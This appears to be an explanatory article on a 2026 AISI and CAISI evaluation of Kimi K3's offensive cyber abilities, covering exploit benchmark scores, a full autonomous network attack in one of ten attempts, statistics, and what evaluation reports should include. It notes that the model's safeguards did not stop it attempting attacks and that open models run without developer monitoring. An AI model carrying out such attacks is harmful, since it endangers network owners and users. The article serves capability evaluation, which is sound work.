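In July 2026, AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with models from other developers. They used the same benchmarks for every model, so the results avoid many of the problems with comparing results from different system cards. They also switched off the system-level safeguards on closed American models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

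| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 consistently scored above GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, and well below the best American models. Readers need to know how partial credit works to interpret its ExploitBench score. Kimi K3 scored 32% by reaching some of the earlier milestones, without completing any attack.

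A reader also can't compare this 32% with the 78.5% that OpenAI reports for Sol on the same benchmark, because OpenAI pooled five attempts and CAISI doesn't state how many attempts its scores include. The number of flaws for which each model achieved code execution is easier to interpret. If Kimi K3 had one attempt at each flaw, its zero successes would put a 95% upper bound of 7% on its average success rate. More attempts would lower the bound.

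Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in ten attempts at The Last Ones. This average obscures the most important attempt, which completed all 32 steps, while the other nine averaged about 15. CAISI and AISI rightly treat the full completion as evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access.

One success in ten attempts gives much less evidence about how often a model would succeed than about whether it can. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who can retry unnoticed has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A 10% success rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks next to 70%, especially for a model that anyone can download and run without a developer's monitoring.

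Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of their tests, and they call the results preliminary. They combined scores from different benchmarks into one scale, on which 400 points represent ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, if one model solves a task 50% of the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score on this scale comes only from ExploitBench, while the other models' scores come from a wider range of tasks. If Kimi K3 is unusually weak at building exploits, the scale understates its overall ability.

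Testing the models under the same conditions doesn't guarantee equally good elicitation either. CAISI gives the token limit for The Last Ones, but it doesn't describe the scaffold, the tools or how much they were adapted to each model. A scaffold developed on American models might suit Kimi K3 less well. This is unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as 0 versus 20 successful exploits, but it could matter when results are closer.

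### What a report should include

Evaluators are still working out common standards for reporting. In July 2026, AISI announced that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice.

AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of money, but it can also give tasks different numbers of attempts. Reporting "ten attempts per task" would then be inaccurate, and readers would need the number for each task and the stopping rule.

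The most useful addition to any report is a file with the number of attempts and successes on each task. Readers could then calculate whichever measure they need and compare two models on only the tasks both were given. If publishing task names would help attackers or spoil the test, evaluators can use code numbers instead, as long as they keep the same ones across reports.

Before anyone compares one pass@k figure with another, both reports should give these facts:

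- **Model:** the exact version, its reasoning effort, and which safeguards were on.
- **Tasks:** how many the evaluators ran, which they left out and why, and whether solutions were public.
- **Attempts:** the number per task, the value of k, the formula, and any rule for stopping early.
- **Limits:** tokens, turns, time and money per attempt, and how many failures reached a limit.
- **Harness:** the scaffold and its version, the tools, internet access, and any hints.
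- **Scoring:** what counts as a success, whether partial progress earns credit, and how many submissions and how much feedback the agent got.
- **Corrections:** how the evaluators treated refusals, crashes and cheating, and how many attempts they excluded or repeated.
- **Uncertainty:** the error bars, and whether they apply to the tested tasks or to a wider population.
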